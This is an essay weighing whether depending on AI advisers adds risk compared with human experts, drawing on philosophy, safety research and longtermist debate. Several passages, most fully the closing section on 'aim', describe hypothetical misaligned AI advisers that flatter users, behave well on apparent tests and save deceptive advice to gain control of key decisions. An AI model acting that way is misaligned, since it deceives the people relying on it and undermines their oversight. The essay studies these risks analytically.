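# Is relying on AI advice riskier than relying on human experts?

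## What is being compared

An adviser is a person, an institution or an AI system that recommends what to believe or do while someone else decides. Most consequential decisions rely on one. Patients take the drug their doctor names, ministers fund the flood defences their engineers propose, and governments rely largely on intelligence agencies to judge foreign threats. People now also consult large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, about symptoms, contracts and pensions. Some researchers hope that AI will also advise governments on whether a new technology might end civilisation. Both AI and human advice are sometimes wrong, so counting the AI's failures cannot by itself show whether relying on it makes anyone less safe.

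### When advice becomes the decision

Formally, an adviser recommends, and someone else has the authority to decide and takes the blame. How much that division means depends on how much time the decider has to check the advice. If a benefits officer receives 120 recommendations in an eight-hour day, and checking one properly takes an hour, the officer can check eight, and only by approving the other 112 unread. The officer signs all 120, but the adviser made the decision in 112 cases.

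This is dependence, in which the decision-maker follows advice by default because she cannot check it in time. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) draw a similar line for AI. They treat asking a chatbot for background information as ordinary research, which becomes delegation when someone builds the answer into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or little thought. They add that a "human in the loop", a person whose approval the system formally needs, can still end up as a rubber stamp if the machine supplies the framing, the options and the default. The safeguard depends on her having the time, information and incentive to contest the output.

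More checkpoints do not necessarily help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who get too many verification requests may start approving them by habit. Even when a careful judge or physician has the final say, the system may already have changed what she pays attention to and how confident she feels, according to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026).

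Nobody knows how common this is. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that most studies record what people intend to do or say they do, and few observe what people did with the advice. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that refusing to defer will become uncompetitive on more and more decisions, and the benefits officer's arithmetic suggests why that could happen. The essay also points out that people cannot effectively check an AI's output on open-ended work, such as making sure that later AI systems are safe to rely on.

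### People already trust without checking

People depended on experts long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began with things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He considered a layperson who has not done the research behind an expert's claim, might never be able to do it, cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig held that the layperson can still believe the claim rationally if they have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons concern the expert's training and inquiry, and add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself.

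A person who relies on an expert can check up on that expert only by asking another expert, whom they must also trust. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

Experts are in the same position outside their own specialty, and often inside it. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps 50 more on collecting data, then split into five groups for the analysis, which measured 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own paper was produced. None could have revised the theory that the result bore on, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

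*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) starts from the same everyday reliance on doctors, lawyers and auditors, and argues that some AI systems also qualify as authorities in their domains. Lange thinks a user should treat the AI's verdict as one weighty reason alongside her own, rather than as a replacement for them. She should hold back from relying on it when the question lies outside the system's tested domain, when there are signs of bias, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when she knows something the AI probably did not consider. This is sensible advice for a specialist who has time to weigh reasons, but it gives less help to someone who is dependent in the sense above, because she lacks that time.

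Trust in human experts and trust in AI also have different grounds. Hardwig's layperson relies on facts about how the expert reached a view, including that colleagues could expose a fraud. Trust in an AI system depends more on its track record. A long record on similar cases may be as good a reason for trust as a diploma, or better. On a question without precedent, neither the AI nor the human experts have a track record.

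### Added risk

AI advice is compared with the human experts and institutions that would otherwise give the advice, and the human baseline is how often and how severely they fail. Added risk is the risk with AI advice minus the risk without it, and it can be negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that on some task a human adviser errs in 10% of cases and an AI errs in 4%. The risk of following the AI is 4%, but its added risk compared with following the human is minus 6 percentage points. In a thousand cases, the AI would make 40 mistakes and the human would make 100. The AI could seem dangerous to someone who counts its 40 mistakes without comparing them with the human's 100.

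However, the same added risk of minus 6 can involve different gains and losses. If the AI's 40 mistakes all fall on cases the human would also have got wrong, 60 people gain and nobody loses. If they all fall on cases the human would have got right, 100 people gain and 40 suffer a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Those 40 people might reasonably object to being told that the two situations are equivalent.

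Now let some of the AI's errors be of a new and much worse kind. Say every human error costs one unit of harm, so a thousand cases cost 100 units. Of the AI's 40 errors, 39 also cost one unit each, but the last costs 100. The AI's total is 139. It errs less than half as often and does more harm. The quantity that matters is

*added harm = (AI error rate × average harm per AI error) − (human error rate × average harm per human error)*

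and with these error rates the AI comes out worse as soon as its average error is more than two and a half times as harmful as the human one. A single rare error costing more than 61 units is enough to do that.

Testing may not reveal a rare but severe error before it does harm. An error that occurs on average once in a thousand cases has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a trial of a thousand cases, and the adviser would then look excellent. Human advisers can make such errors too, so a fair comparison must count the rare, severe errors of both. If such an error would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects), the comparison depends almost entirely on how probable that error is.

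### Compared with what?

"Without AI advice" can mean several things. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno ask for whom AI advice makes outcomes better or worse, and compared with what. They note that it may help people who cannot find or afford a professional. For those people, the alternative is no adviser at all. A hospital considering replacing a human second reader with AI should compare the AI with human institutions as they are. A health ministry with a fixed budget faces a harder comparison, between the AI and human institutions improved with the same money, which could buy more staff or a routine second opinion.

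The same AI can look safer or riskier depending on which of these it is compared with. Suppose its error rate is still 4%, while people left to themselves err in 25% of cases and the present human adviser errs in 10%. Suppose also that a second human opinion, costing the same as the AI, would reduce the adviser's error rate to 3%. The AI's added risk is then -21 percentage points compared with no adviser, -6 compared with the present adviser, and +1 compared with the adviser plus a second opinion. People who accept all these numbers can still disagree about whether the AI is safe if they use different comparisons.

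Human institutions probably have room to improve. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, judges in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that society reasons much worse than it could, partly because political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe. Poor reasoning lowers the baseline that AI has to beat today, and more money alone may not raise it, because a larger budget leaves those incentives in place.

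The human baseline also changes. Lange worries that experts who defer to AI will lose their skill. If a hospital stops training radiologists, its radiologists in ten years may err in 15% of cases, compared with 10% for their predecessors. An AI that still errs in 4% would then seem safer than before, with its added risk falling from minus 6 points to minus 11, only because the humans got worse.

### How advisers fail

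An adviser can recommend the wrong vaccine because of honest error, capture or misalignment. An adviser makes an honest error when it tries to get the answer right but, for example, misreads the trials. Capture bends advice toward the interests of an outside party, such as an industry, an owner or a foreign state. The manufacturer might have paid for the recommendation, or the company that owns the AI might have tuned it to favour a business partner. A misaligned adviser has aims of its own that differ from those of the people it advises. This could be a consultant who wants the contract renewed, or an AI system that came out of training with a goal nobody intended.

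All of these occur among humans. Hardwig granted that the best experts can be mistaken, and he listed grounds on which a layperson may rationally refuse to defer: the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake for fear of losing standing, or is covering for colleagues. He noticed that such suspicions matter far more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because peers can test the argument and will find the bias, while a layperson has little to go on except the speaker's character.

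Honest error, captured advice and misalignment need different remedies. If honest errors are scattered, a second adviser will catch many of them, and performance on ordinary cases is a fair guide to performance on important ones. Captured advice favours the paying party and may be flawless wherever that party has nothing at stake. A misaligned adviser that understands its situation well enough could behave well on every case that looks like a test. Forethought's essay proposes rules against paying developers to make their AI favour the payer. For hidden aims, it proposes an experiment in which a team makes an AI forecaster as subtly misleading as it can, to see whether the people it advises notice. If they do not, the essay argues, people should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about the medium and long term.

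Some failures, such as flattery, don't fit the scheme well. An AI whose training rewarded it for pleasing users may tell them what they already believe. The closest label is mild misalignment, since no outsider has corrupted the AI and it hasn't simply made a mistake.

### Where the question comes from

Hospitals and ministries have practical reasons to make this comparison, but much of the argument about it comes from longtermists, who give great moral weight to the effects of present choices on the far future. Their central worry is existential catastrophe, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts its probability by 2100 at one in six. Many longtermists also believe that humanity is living through what EA Forum's *Time of perils* describes as a period of unusually high existential risk, after which the danger will fall if humanity survives.

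The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on that fall, as the philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose the risk is 20% per century. If it stays there permanently, humanity can expect only about four more centuries' worth of value, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of one century. If the risk drops to 0.1% after two centuries, those who survive until then can expect about a thousand centuries' worth, and the same cut is worth sixteen. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, attributes the drop to growing wisdom. Thorstad finds this unconvincing because neither explains why wisdom should rise so steeply. He calculates that even uniting all nations would make survival at most twenty times as important to whoever governs, a much smaller factor than the drop in risk the argument needs. He doesn't examine whether AI could end the perilous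 period, which he considers too large a subject for his paper.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also expresses the hope that AI forecasters and assistants will help people see dangers coming and avoid catastrophic decisions. The organisation's earlier essay supports this hope by arguing that most extinction risk comes from "unforced errors", because hardly anyone powerful wants extinction. Its author would more than halve their estimate of the chance of an AI takeover if people were going to hold well-calibrated beliefs about that danger. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines every citizen and government with a truthful AI adviser, all of them warning against runaway AI development if, and only if, the danger is real. His argument assumes that people's trust in these advisers is well placed. He admits that their advice may be too hard to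 validate, and that the companies building them have a motive to play down catastrophic risk. The hope therefore rests on comparing possible future AI advisers with present human judgment.

Critics answer that such a plan makes the risk depend on whether the adviser is trustworthy. A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* asks how people who cannot tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could be justified in trusting an AI to report the good ones. The commenter gives the example of a foundation that in 2020 expects human-level AI in 2050 and trains an adviser entirely on its own writings, and asks how that adviser would come to tell the foundation that its forecast was groundless.

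The reply is that people already relied on fallible human advisers. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* argues that AI advice need not be perfect, and that people should defer to it if it leads to better conclusions than they would otherwise reach. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would hand over most high-stakes decisions once the systems are aligned and well tested. The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the reply in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, using the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who must choose ministers far more capable than himself. Hanson doubts that the child does worse when the ministers are smarter, and reports that the large economic literature on agents and those they serve has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, all else equal. But all else may not be equal,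 since he also reports that agents are harder to manage when they can hide what they know and do, and when they can easily coordinate with one another, as copies of a single AI presumably could.

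## The view that AI advice replaces a risk people already bear

On this view, a minister who stops asking a panel of experts and starts asking an AI has swapped one fallible adviser for another. Several writers defend parts of the view, and some of them claim far more for AI than it requires. In steps, it runs:

1. Important decisions will rest on some fallible adviser, human or artificial.
2. AI advisers will be at least as accurate and well-meaning as the human advisers they replace.
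3. The failures of AI advisers will be no harder to survive than those of human advisers.
4. So dependence on AI advisers adds no risk.

Premise 2 limits how often advice goes wrong, and premise 3 limits how much damage a failure does. If both hold, and people seek advice on the same decisions and check it as carefully as before, AI advice cannot do more total harm than human advice did. But those habits may change, because people will seek advice on decisions they used to make alone when it costs almost nothing, and someone who has found an AI reliable for a year may stop checking its advice.

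### Why AI might be the better adviser

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes beyond advice and proposes letting AI make most high-stakes decisions, expecting it to surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution did not shape human character to be moral, but developers can try to make AI moral, so the blogger sees little limit on how compassionate or scrupulous it could become. Competence will matter because a world with superintelligent AI will face problems like dividing up the resources of space, or stopping small groups from threatening whole civilisations. Some of those decisions may also have to be made faster than any human can manage. Bentham's Bulldog would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, but concedes that Claude is too incoherent to be president.

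Bentham's Bulldog expects a future under human control to go badly by most moral standards, since people give almost no weight to wild animals and may give none to digital minds (AI systems that can have experiences). Handing control to AI therefore "must only beat the alternative". This was a reply to people who fear that an AI's moral conclusions would look alien, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary mistakes.

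Bentham's Bulldog argues against leaving people in charge with AI as their adviser, because a human veto over a wiser AI would be like a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people would ignore the moral advice they most needed, because it would be the advice they least wanted to hear. But the chess comparison relies on Carlsen's visible record of winning, and an adviser on an unprecedented political decision has no such record.

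Finnveden makes a more cautious case in *Project ideas*. He wants good AI advice soon because people will soon face hard decisions about how likely AI systems are to seize power, which treaties could prevent it, how to treat digital minds, and what to do if destructive technology becomes cheap. As in his Forethought essay on unforced errors, he expects excellent, trusted advice to make an AI takeover much less likely. He worries that AI may become dangerous before it becomes good at giving advice about the danger, so he would speed up progress on AI advice.

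Finnveden also explains how people could learn that an AI adviser is good. Experimenters can control what an AI has seen, which is much harder with a human expert. They can train a model only on text from before a certain date, ask it to forecast events that have since happened, score the forecasts, and try again with another training method. If a model keeps answering unseen questions correctly, that is some evidence of both skill and honesty. He hopes methods that succeed in these tests will also work for subjects such as ethics, where nobody can look up the answer. That step is the weakest, because forecasting elections well is little evidence of good judgment about population ethics, and a misaligned adviser might do it too.

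### Stricter standards of truth

The case for well-meaning AI advisers also draws on *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which argues that society can demand more truthfulness from AI than from people. The paper proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A person held to this standard could not tell white lies or assert anything that experts think is probably wrong.

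Under the standard, an evaluator checks what the AI says against the facts, whatever the AI may believe. Evans and colleagues chose this over a sincerity test because a system that gains from asserting a falsehood could pass such a test by coming to believe the falsehood.

They think high standards of truthfulness would have fewer drawbacks for AI than for people. Machines may be able to meet standards that even trained scientists and lawyers sometimes miss, and evaluating machines' statements could be cheaper. Developers might also build systems that cannot lie even when their owner orders them to. People have a stronger claim than machines to the freedom to lie, which can protect their privacy.

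But Evans and colleagues want stricter standards partly because the usual restraints on lying work poorly on AI. Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish in a machine. An AI may not care about its reputation. A company that lies through software needs no human accomplices, so it has fewer potential whistleblowers. The paper therefore supports premise 2 only if someone builds truthful systems and enforces the standards, and Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody yet knew how to build systems that would meet them consistently.

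Political interests might also capture the body that enforces the truthfulness standard and use it for censorship or propaganda. To limit this danger, Evans and colleagues would target only egregious falsehoods, let AI systems propose unorthodox theories, and keep judges from relying heavily on precedent. Even a perfectly truthful adviser could give bad advice by leaving out the most important fact.

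### The conditions for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for AI to meet before it takes over most critical decisions. There must be strong evidence that the AI is not scheming, either from consistently good behaviour in important situations where it could have misbehaved or from research into its inner workings. It must be good at philosophy, which a survey of professional philosophers could help establish. It must be willing to revise its values. It must also be coherent enough to change them only for good reasons, which current AIs are not. It must be intelligent enough for the decisions it gets, which for most decisions means vastly more intelligent than humans. Finally, it must do well on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then there must be a period in which people make the high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

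Few people would worry about an adviser that had met all six conditions, but opponents doubt that anyone could tell when one had. Assuming that someone could means assuming most of premise 2. One reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter objected that it is difficult both to solve alignment and to verify that the solution will hold permanently. Philosophical skill is also hard to verify. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog calls success reasonably likely but not guaranteed, and grants that answers to philosophical questions are generally impossible to verify. If an AI claimed to have settled population ethics, philosophers who have never agreed on the subject would have to grade it. One suggestion is to have AIs design the tests, but Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for a Forethought podcast, was sceptical that this would work well enough.

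Bentham's Bulldog told a reader who doubted that AI can reason morally that people should hand over to AI if they have guarantees, and that alignment is no objection in principle, because in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved it or be dead. One reason given is that a misaligned superintelligence would have killed everyone, so survival would show that the AI was aligned. This test is useless for choosing an adviser, because people learn the result only after taking the risk. The other, more practical reason is that methods for understanding AI are improving, and people can hand over a little at a time as their assurance grows.

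The conditional claim also doesn't cover advice that people take before its conditions hold. To cover that advice, premise 2 has to be true of systems already in use. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) tests this on a small scale. It takes four invented requests for advice and compares the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with its author's account of what a good adviser would say.

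In the most serious case, the chief executive of a leading AI company asks whether to pause development. The safety team cannot rule out that the newest model is deceiving them, and rivals are reportedly pressing ahead. The author judged the answers "fairly bad". The models mostly produced detailed strategic analysis, and rarely asked whether one person should make this decision alone or whether the chief executive's belief that the company has a better safety culture might be self-serving. They did better when a legislative aide asked which health bills to prioritise, and a couple mentioned, though only in passing, that a politically unrewarding bill on pandemic preparedness could matter a great deal.

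The author spent a couple of days on the exercise and used personal judgment as the standard. More importantly for premise 2, nobody asked a management consultant or a board member the same questions. Human advisers who depend on a chief executive for their fees might also hesitate to question that executive's motives.

### Better human advisers

It is hard to deny premise 1, that important decisions will rest on some fallible adviser, but it doesn't establish which adviser they should rest on. An AI that advises better than today's human institutions may not advise better than those institutions would if they were improved.

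Bentham's Bulldog accepts that human decision-making has improved greatly over time, but doubts that it will improve enough before the most important choices become permanent. On this account, past societies that consulted an AI would have avoided some of their worst moral errors but still committed others. The reply is strongest where there is a deadline and where people resist the right answer for selfish reasons. It is much weaker for a hospital choosing how to read its scans, which has no such deadline and little motive to prefer wrong answers.

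AI can also improve the human advisers. Finnveden lists tools that would search a person's stated views for contradictions, check facts as she works, or show her how people with other ideologies would respond to an argument. He wants experiments to test whether such tools help people answer difficult questions. He also suggests an organisation modelled on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it publishes its research in enough detail for others to check parts of it. If AI did much of the research, such an organisation could cover many more subjects. An official who uses AI to criticise her own draft gets much of the benefit of AI advice and can still disagree with it, but this takes time that an official who depends on AI lacks.

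### Do people ask more of AI than of each other?

Many critics distrust AI advice because nobody can see how the system reached it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reply that human decision-makers never offer that kind of transparency either. A judge's stated reasons do not reveal the mental process behind the ruling, and people often misjudge their own motives. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for support. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable. Yet in 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions.

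Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the required level of transparency should depend on the stakes, whether a person or an AI is deciding. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "design" explanations, which describe how the parts of a system work together, and "intentional" explanations, which cite beliefs and desires, as when Mary stays at home because she is saving for a house. People ask one another for intentional explanations, and Zerilli and colleagues want something equivalent from AI. For example, an insurer's system could show a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

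Psychology may partly explain the double standard. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues attribute it to people's mistaken belief that they understand how others make decisions.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard with two arguments, the first of which concerns design. Before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed and killed 189 people, an automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max had pushed the aircraft's nose down. In intentional terms, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. Investigators who stopped at that explanation would miss the design fault, which was heavy reliance on a single sensor that had failed. Engineers can inspect and change a program in ways that nobody can with a brain. According to Günther and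 Kasirzadeh, this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms decide than for what other people decide, which gives them a default reason to demand more transparency from algorithms. They allow that other considerations can override this reason, such as the loss of a powerful but opaque tool.

Their second argument is that some systems have no intentional explanation, only a design explanation. They imagine a neural network that recognises dogs from 1,200 pixel values, where the deciding feature is a quantity such as *x*₁⁷ · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³. No one can translate that into a belief about dogs. Other software can produce a readable approximation, but no one can confirm that it matches what the network computed.

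Zerilli and colleagues argue persuasively that an AI adviser should not be barred merely for failing a standard that judges also fail. Günther and Kasirzadeh are persuasive about what investigators should be able to examine after an accident. But their first argument is that AI should be inspected more closely because closer inspection is possible, and this does not show that AI is more dangerous.

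Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but thinks what matters is what the hidden processes in each might produce. Those in human minds evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone and have a long record, whereas those in AI systems change quickly and vary with the data and goals that developers choose. He writes that no human decision-maker would choose to turn the universe into paper clips, but an AI might if philosophers such as Nick Bostrom are right about the danger. Similarly, he argues that people will be racist in predictable ways, but AI may find new ways to be racist and hide them better.

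Hill is too generous in calling human processes "safe", since human advisers have persuaded governments to make harmful decisions. Still, his point about familiarity holds, because courts, audits and second opinions developed in response to human failings and may work less well on failings that no human has.

Zerilli and colleagues anticipated some objections of this sort. One is that a single algorithm can make decisions affecting millions of people. They answer that a supreme court or a head of government can too, and that higher stakes call for more scrutiny in either case. Another is that no one can fire or imprison an algorithm. They answer that such threats exist to correct bad motives, which machines lack. This second answer fits the risk-scoring tools they had in mind in 2018, but not a misaligned adviser or a chatbot whose training rewarded flattery.

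### Fewer failures can be harder to survive

Even if AI advisers prove more accurate and better-intentioned than people, premise 3 would still need its own defence. If a thousand towns each had a water engineer with a 1% chance each year of giving advice that makes the supply unsafe, an average of ten towns a year would lose their water, and their neighbours would send tankers. If a single AI advised all thousand towns instead, with a 0.5% chance each year of making the same mistake everywhere, the average would fall to five towns a year. The AI would be twice as reliable, but when it failed, every town would lose its water at once and none could send tankers to the others.

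Finnveden is hopeful about AI advice, but he describes ways in which its failures could last longer than human ones. Until now, gaining influence has partly depended on having accurate beliefs. If AI makes all the decisions that matter, people can keep their influence while their own judgment gets worse. Some may ask their AI assistants to shield them from arguments they currently find repugnant, and so never discover that the arguments were right. He warns that if reasoning deteriorates far enough, people may lose the judgment they would need to switch to something better.

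The capture of an AI could also be harder to survive than the capture of human experts. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay argued that states and companies can completely rewrite an AI, which they cannot yet do to a person, so whoever captured the AI would capture every institution relying on it. Bentham's Bulldog replied that an AI controlled by a corporation would presumably not be virtuous, and so would not qualify to be handed power. The reader answered that a corporation could build a virtuous AI, wait until people had handed it power, and then use its access to the AI to take control. The essay proposes safeguards, including an international project to build the AIs and a rule that models from several companies must agree on a plan while outside investigators watch for collusion. The agreement rule only helps if the models do not share the same mistakes or hidden controller.

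Supporters can fairly respond that keeping power in human hands may also lead to failures that are impossible to survive. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods, and fears that a future run by humans could make digital minds suffer on an enormous scale. But people who keep control can still hand it over later, and once they do, they may be unable to take it back. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this makes human control the safer starting point, but recommends that any early handover include a legal procedure for reversing it, similar to a constitutional convention. The procedure would work only if the AI obeyed it, and people would need to verify that it would before handing over control.

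## The view that AI advice adds a new kind of risk

Someone can accept that AI advisers will make fewer mistakes than people and still think that depending on them adds risk. AI may make advice less varied, it may replace people whose cooperation institutions now need, and it may have aims of its own. Any one of these worries could be justified even if the others were not.

### Variety

When many flawed advisers disagree, at least one may be right. The variety argument has two premises: that human advisers tend to go wrong on different cases, and that AI will create a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one system or on systems that fail alike. If both are true, a person who gets bad advice in one place will get the same bad advice everywhere else.

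Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor misses a rare disease in 30% of the patients who have it, and an AI misses it in 10%. A patient who gets only one opinion should prefer the AI. But if she sees three doctors whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all of them miss the disease is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If she visits three hospitals that use the same AI, the second and third opinions add nothing, and the chance of a miss stays at 10%.

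In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman make a related argument about hiring and lending. They object more to the uniformity of algorithmic decisions than to their arbitrariness. They imagine a manager who interviews only applicants wearing purple shoelaces. The firm will miss good workers, but Creel and Hellman deny that the rule's arbitrariness wrongs the people it rejects, because an employer doesn't owe applicants a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently. Those people can also apply elsewhere. But when most employers screen applicants with the same software, one quirk can shut the same people out of a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that helps employers find good workers may not have a strong enough one.

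Breaking up a monopoly might not restore variety, since rival companies often train their systems on the same data. Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness. In their example, ten of a thousand applicants are well qualified. One program overlooks only Juan, and another overlooks only Alice. If employers pick one of the two programs at random for each decision, they lose no accuracy, and both Juan and Alice have a chance of getting an interview somewhere.

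This argument is about fairness to the person left out, and it doesn't show that uniform software does more harm in total. Uniformity does more total harm only if one right answer can protect people from many wrong ones, as when a single health agency notices a contaminated vaccine and warns the rest. Sometimes variety makes things worse. If ten laboratories each ask a different, independent adviser whether a dangerous virus experiment is safe, and each adviser has a 1% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one laboratory goes ahead is almost 10%. With one shared adviser the chance is 1%, though all ten laboratories would go ahead if that adviser were wrong.

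The premise about human advisers may also be false. If doctors who learned from the same textbooks all miss the disease in the same 15% of cases, second opinions from them cannot bring the patient's risk below 15%, and she is better off with the AI after all. So the argument depends on whether AI systems share more of their errors than human experts do, which researchers can measure.

### Human involvement

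Governments and companies may treat people well partly because they need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this need has restrained institutions at least as much as votes and consumer choice have. A state that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and if it needs educated workers and willing soldiers, it also has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

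Nobody has seen a state that could do without people entirely, so this restraint is easy to overlook. Kulveit and colleagues' nearest example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison is suggestive, but they do not estimate how much weaker the restraint is in such states.

Applied to advice, the argument has these premises:

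1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and judgment.
2. AI will replace much of that work and judgment, including the work of advisers, because institutions that keep humans in these roles will fall behind those that don't.
3. Elections, laws and other formal controls will not make up for the lost restraint.

A minister who wants to postpone an election indefinitely needs lawyers to write a justification and officials to plan the details, and some of them may resign or call a newspaper. If an AI can do all of this work overnight, she no longer needs them. This can happen even if the AI is not hostile and does exactly what she asked. Developers could train it to refuse, but the restraint would then depend on a few companies, and on whoever can put pressure on them, instead of on hundreds of officials who each make up their own minds.

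Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Anyone reviewing the AI's reasoning might need another AI's help. Repairing one institution could also weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could permanently disempower humanity, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

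The argument is much stronger for the automation of whole economies than for advice alone. A government that took all its advice from AI would still need human taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. But it would lose the advisers who might have objected, which matters because advisers often hear of a bad plan first. Taking advice also does not always mean giving up power. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, deference to AI is not inherently a problem. It becomes disempowering if, for example, it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not authentically their own.

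*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, gives the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Its author argues that if AI systems are aligned, the people who own capital or hold high office will keep their power. They will receive the income that AI produces, and they can ask a truthful AI whether they are about to lose control. Only a few states and companies would have to cooperate to prevent that loss. The likely result is an extreme concentration of power among humans. For everyone to lose power, the AI would probably have to be misaligned, and the danger would come from its aims. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite alignment being solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a loss of power to misaligned AI, and adds that people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged.

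A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author answers part of this in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. If several neighbouring states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to be the first to commit to a position they could not back down from. The co-author is unsure whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together.

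The notes are convincing on the narrow point that presidents and chief executives would probably keep their power if AI did what they wanted. But their author accepts that a state which no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them, and this is enough for AI to add a serious risk for most people.

### Aim

A misaligned adviser, unlike an honest one, might save its bad advice for the moment when it would do the most damage. The aim argument runs:

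1. Honest errors mostly scatter. They point in different directions and affect trivial and important decisions alike.
2. Training may produce a misaligned AI that can tell when bad advice would serve its own aims.
3. Until then, such an AI will advise well, because good advice earns it trust and influence.

Its bad advice would therefore be rare, would always serve the same goal, and would concern the decisions that most affected that goal.

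Suppose a government follows 10,000 recommendations a year, and one of them is about whether to let an AI run its military networks without human approval. A human adviser who errs at random in 1% of cases makes about a hundred mistakes and has a 1% chance of getting that decision wrong. A misaligned AI gives 9,999 good recommendations and then recommends handing over the networks. Its error rate is 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the human's, but it was certain to get the most important decision wrong.

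Nobody would know beforehand whether the AI was misaligned. If *p* is the probability that it is, and *e* is its error rate if it is honest, then

*chance of bad advice on the crucial decision = p + (1 − p) × e*

With *e* at 0.01%, the AI becomes more dangerous than the human on that decision once *p* exceeds about 1%. Making the AI more accurate barely helps, because the chance of bad advice would still be *p* even if *e* fell to zero. A low average error rate does not rule out this risk, because it mostly measures *e*, and a misaligned adviser that behaves well on ordinary questions can have the same record as an honest one.

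Asking for more opinions might not help either. Statisticians divide an adviser's error into bias, which is how far its average answer lies from the truth, and variance, which is how widely its answers scatter around that average:

*error = bias² + variance*

Averaging several answers cancels much of the variance but leaves the bias. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by asking OpenAI's o4-mini difficult science questions many times and averaging up to 32 answers. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging the advice of 32 copies of a misaligned adviser would likewise leave the misalignment in place.

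However, the experiments mainly tested which kind of error AI systems make, and the results weaken premise 2. Hägele and colleagues put questions about science, general knowledge, programming and safety to models including o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from scatter. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were at least as scattered as those of smaller versions. They conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

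That is good evidence about ordinary failures but weak evidence about *p*, because an AI that saved its bad advice for one decision in 10,000 would hardly affect these averages. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training objectives behind their tasks were close to what developers intended. They worry that if developers trained an AI toward the wrong objective, bias would come to dominate as the system grew more capable. The models they tested also date from 2025.

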